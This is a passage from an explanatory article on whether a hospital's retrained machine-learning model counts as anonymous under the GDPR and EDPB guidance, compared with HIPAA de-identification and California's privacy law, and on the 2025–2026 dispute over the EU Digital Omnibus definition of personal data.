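The GDPR's limits on how long personal data can be kept probably still apply to a hospital that only stores the retrained model. The EDPB accepts that data can be anonymous even if the original still exists, but only for those who cannot use the original to identify anyone. The hospital holds the raw table, the names and its generalisation rules, so it can trace a generalised row back to a few patients at most, and often to one.

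It is less clear whether the model's weights are personal data for the hospital. The hospital could easily run the strongest attacks on them, but it would learn only what its own records already contain. It is safer to treat the model as personal data for as long as the raw table exists. This adds little work, since the hospital must protect the raw table, answer patients' requests and observe retention limits anyway. Retraining removes none of those duties, and the original model needs its own assessment.

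How the hospital stores its data can also affect whether models it has already released count as anonymous. In an EDPB example, a media company shares data that nobody can trace to individuals without information on the company's servers. The data are anonymous for the recipient, who would not break into the servers. But the company's security is out of date, so criminals who intercepted the data could probably steal that information too, and for them the data are not anonymous. The company therefore improves its security before it reassesses the data.

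A thief who stole the hospital's code, group boundaries or patient lists could attack a released model much more easily, even without the raw table. The EDPB says a security incident may require a new assessment. If the hospital deletes the raw table, the original model and its backups, the retrained model may become anonymous for the hospital too, provided it passes the same tests as for an outsider.

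### The cost of using the word too early

The GDPR applies to anonymising data, even if the result is anonymous. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for generalising the table and, because the table contains health data, one of the law's special exemptions. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation that is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. A hospital that collected the data to treat patients and now wants to sell a model should not rely on this presumption.

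It also has to tell patients that it will use their data this way, and to keep records of the method and the tests. It should not call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. If its assessment was wrong from the start, it has been sharing personal data, possibly without a legal basis. In 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over data described as anonymous.

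### How American rules differ

The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, give a hospital two ways to de-identify patient data. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that anyone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. It may keep the year of a date but not the day or month, must group ages of 90 and over together, and may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 people. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is very small, and documents the reasons.

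Safe Harbor does not set a minimum group size. Golle's figures suggest that its treatment of birth dates and ZIP codes is effective, but the hospital can leave diagnoses and blood results exact even when the combination is rare. Such a table would fail No Record Isolation in Europe but might still comply with HIPAA. But if an audit of the model identified a real patient, the hospital could hardly claim that it did not know of the risk.

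Expert Determination is closer to the contextual approach and suits a trained model better, because the expert can consider the buyer, the exact columns and the results of attacks. Both routes focus on whether a person can be identified, so neither directly covers whether a model reveals someone's membership in the training data or a diagnosis shared by a whole group.

California's consumer privacy law has a broader test. Goldsteen and colleagues cite its original wording, which defined deidentified information as information that could not reasonably identify or be linked to a particular consumer. The current definition also excludes information that someone could reasonably use to infer something about a particular consumer. The group of four cancer patients would probably not meet the current definition.

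A business must also take reasonable measures against re-identification, promise publicly not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract. The contract is therefore part of the definition in California, whereas the EDPB treats it only as a supporting measure. Since 2025 the law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, so a company cannot argue that weights are exempt because they are only numbers. The law does not cover non-profit hospitals and has separate provisions for patient data deidentified under HIPAA, but a commercial buyer may have to comply with it for other data.

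### The dispute over Europe's definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that lacked reasonable means of identifying the person. PPC Land reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026, mainly to a clause under which data would not become personal for one holder merely because the next could identify someone. Under the clause, the software company could treat the hospital's model as anonymous while selling it to an insurer that knew many of the patients.

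The member states have since rejected the new definition, agreeing their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or otherwise separating data from the information needed to identify people. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow. Until they finish, the hospital has to work with the current definition.

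Rudl also reports that the member states want to let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, if they have a legitimate interest and people can object. That could give companies less reason to anonymise training data, although a hospital would still have to meet the stricter rules on health data.

Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper on personal and "supposedly anonymised" training data by Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. Korff argues that the Commission's new definition would fundamentally undermine data protection and breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He welcomes its withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He also thinks the EU's AI Act would not make up for weaker privacy law because it has unjustified exemptions, including one for testing products before they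 reach the market.

*Context Is Not a Loophole* defends judging anonymity by who holds the data. It argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data under heavier and less transparent arrangements, which does not help the people concerned. The hospital, for example, might share exact records under a contract and avoid the loss of accuracy if careful generalisation, retraining and auditing could never change a model's legal status.

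That is a good reason to accept a contextual assessment when a known partner queries a model under controls the hospital can enforce. The reason is weaker when the hospital sells the weights to a stranger, because it cannot know who will hold them next.
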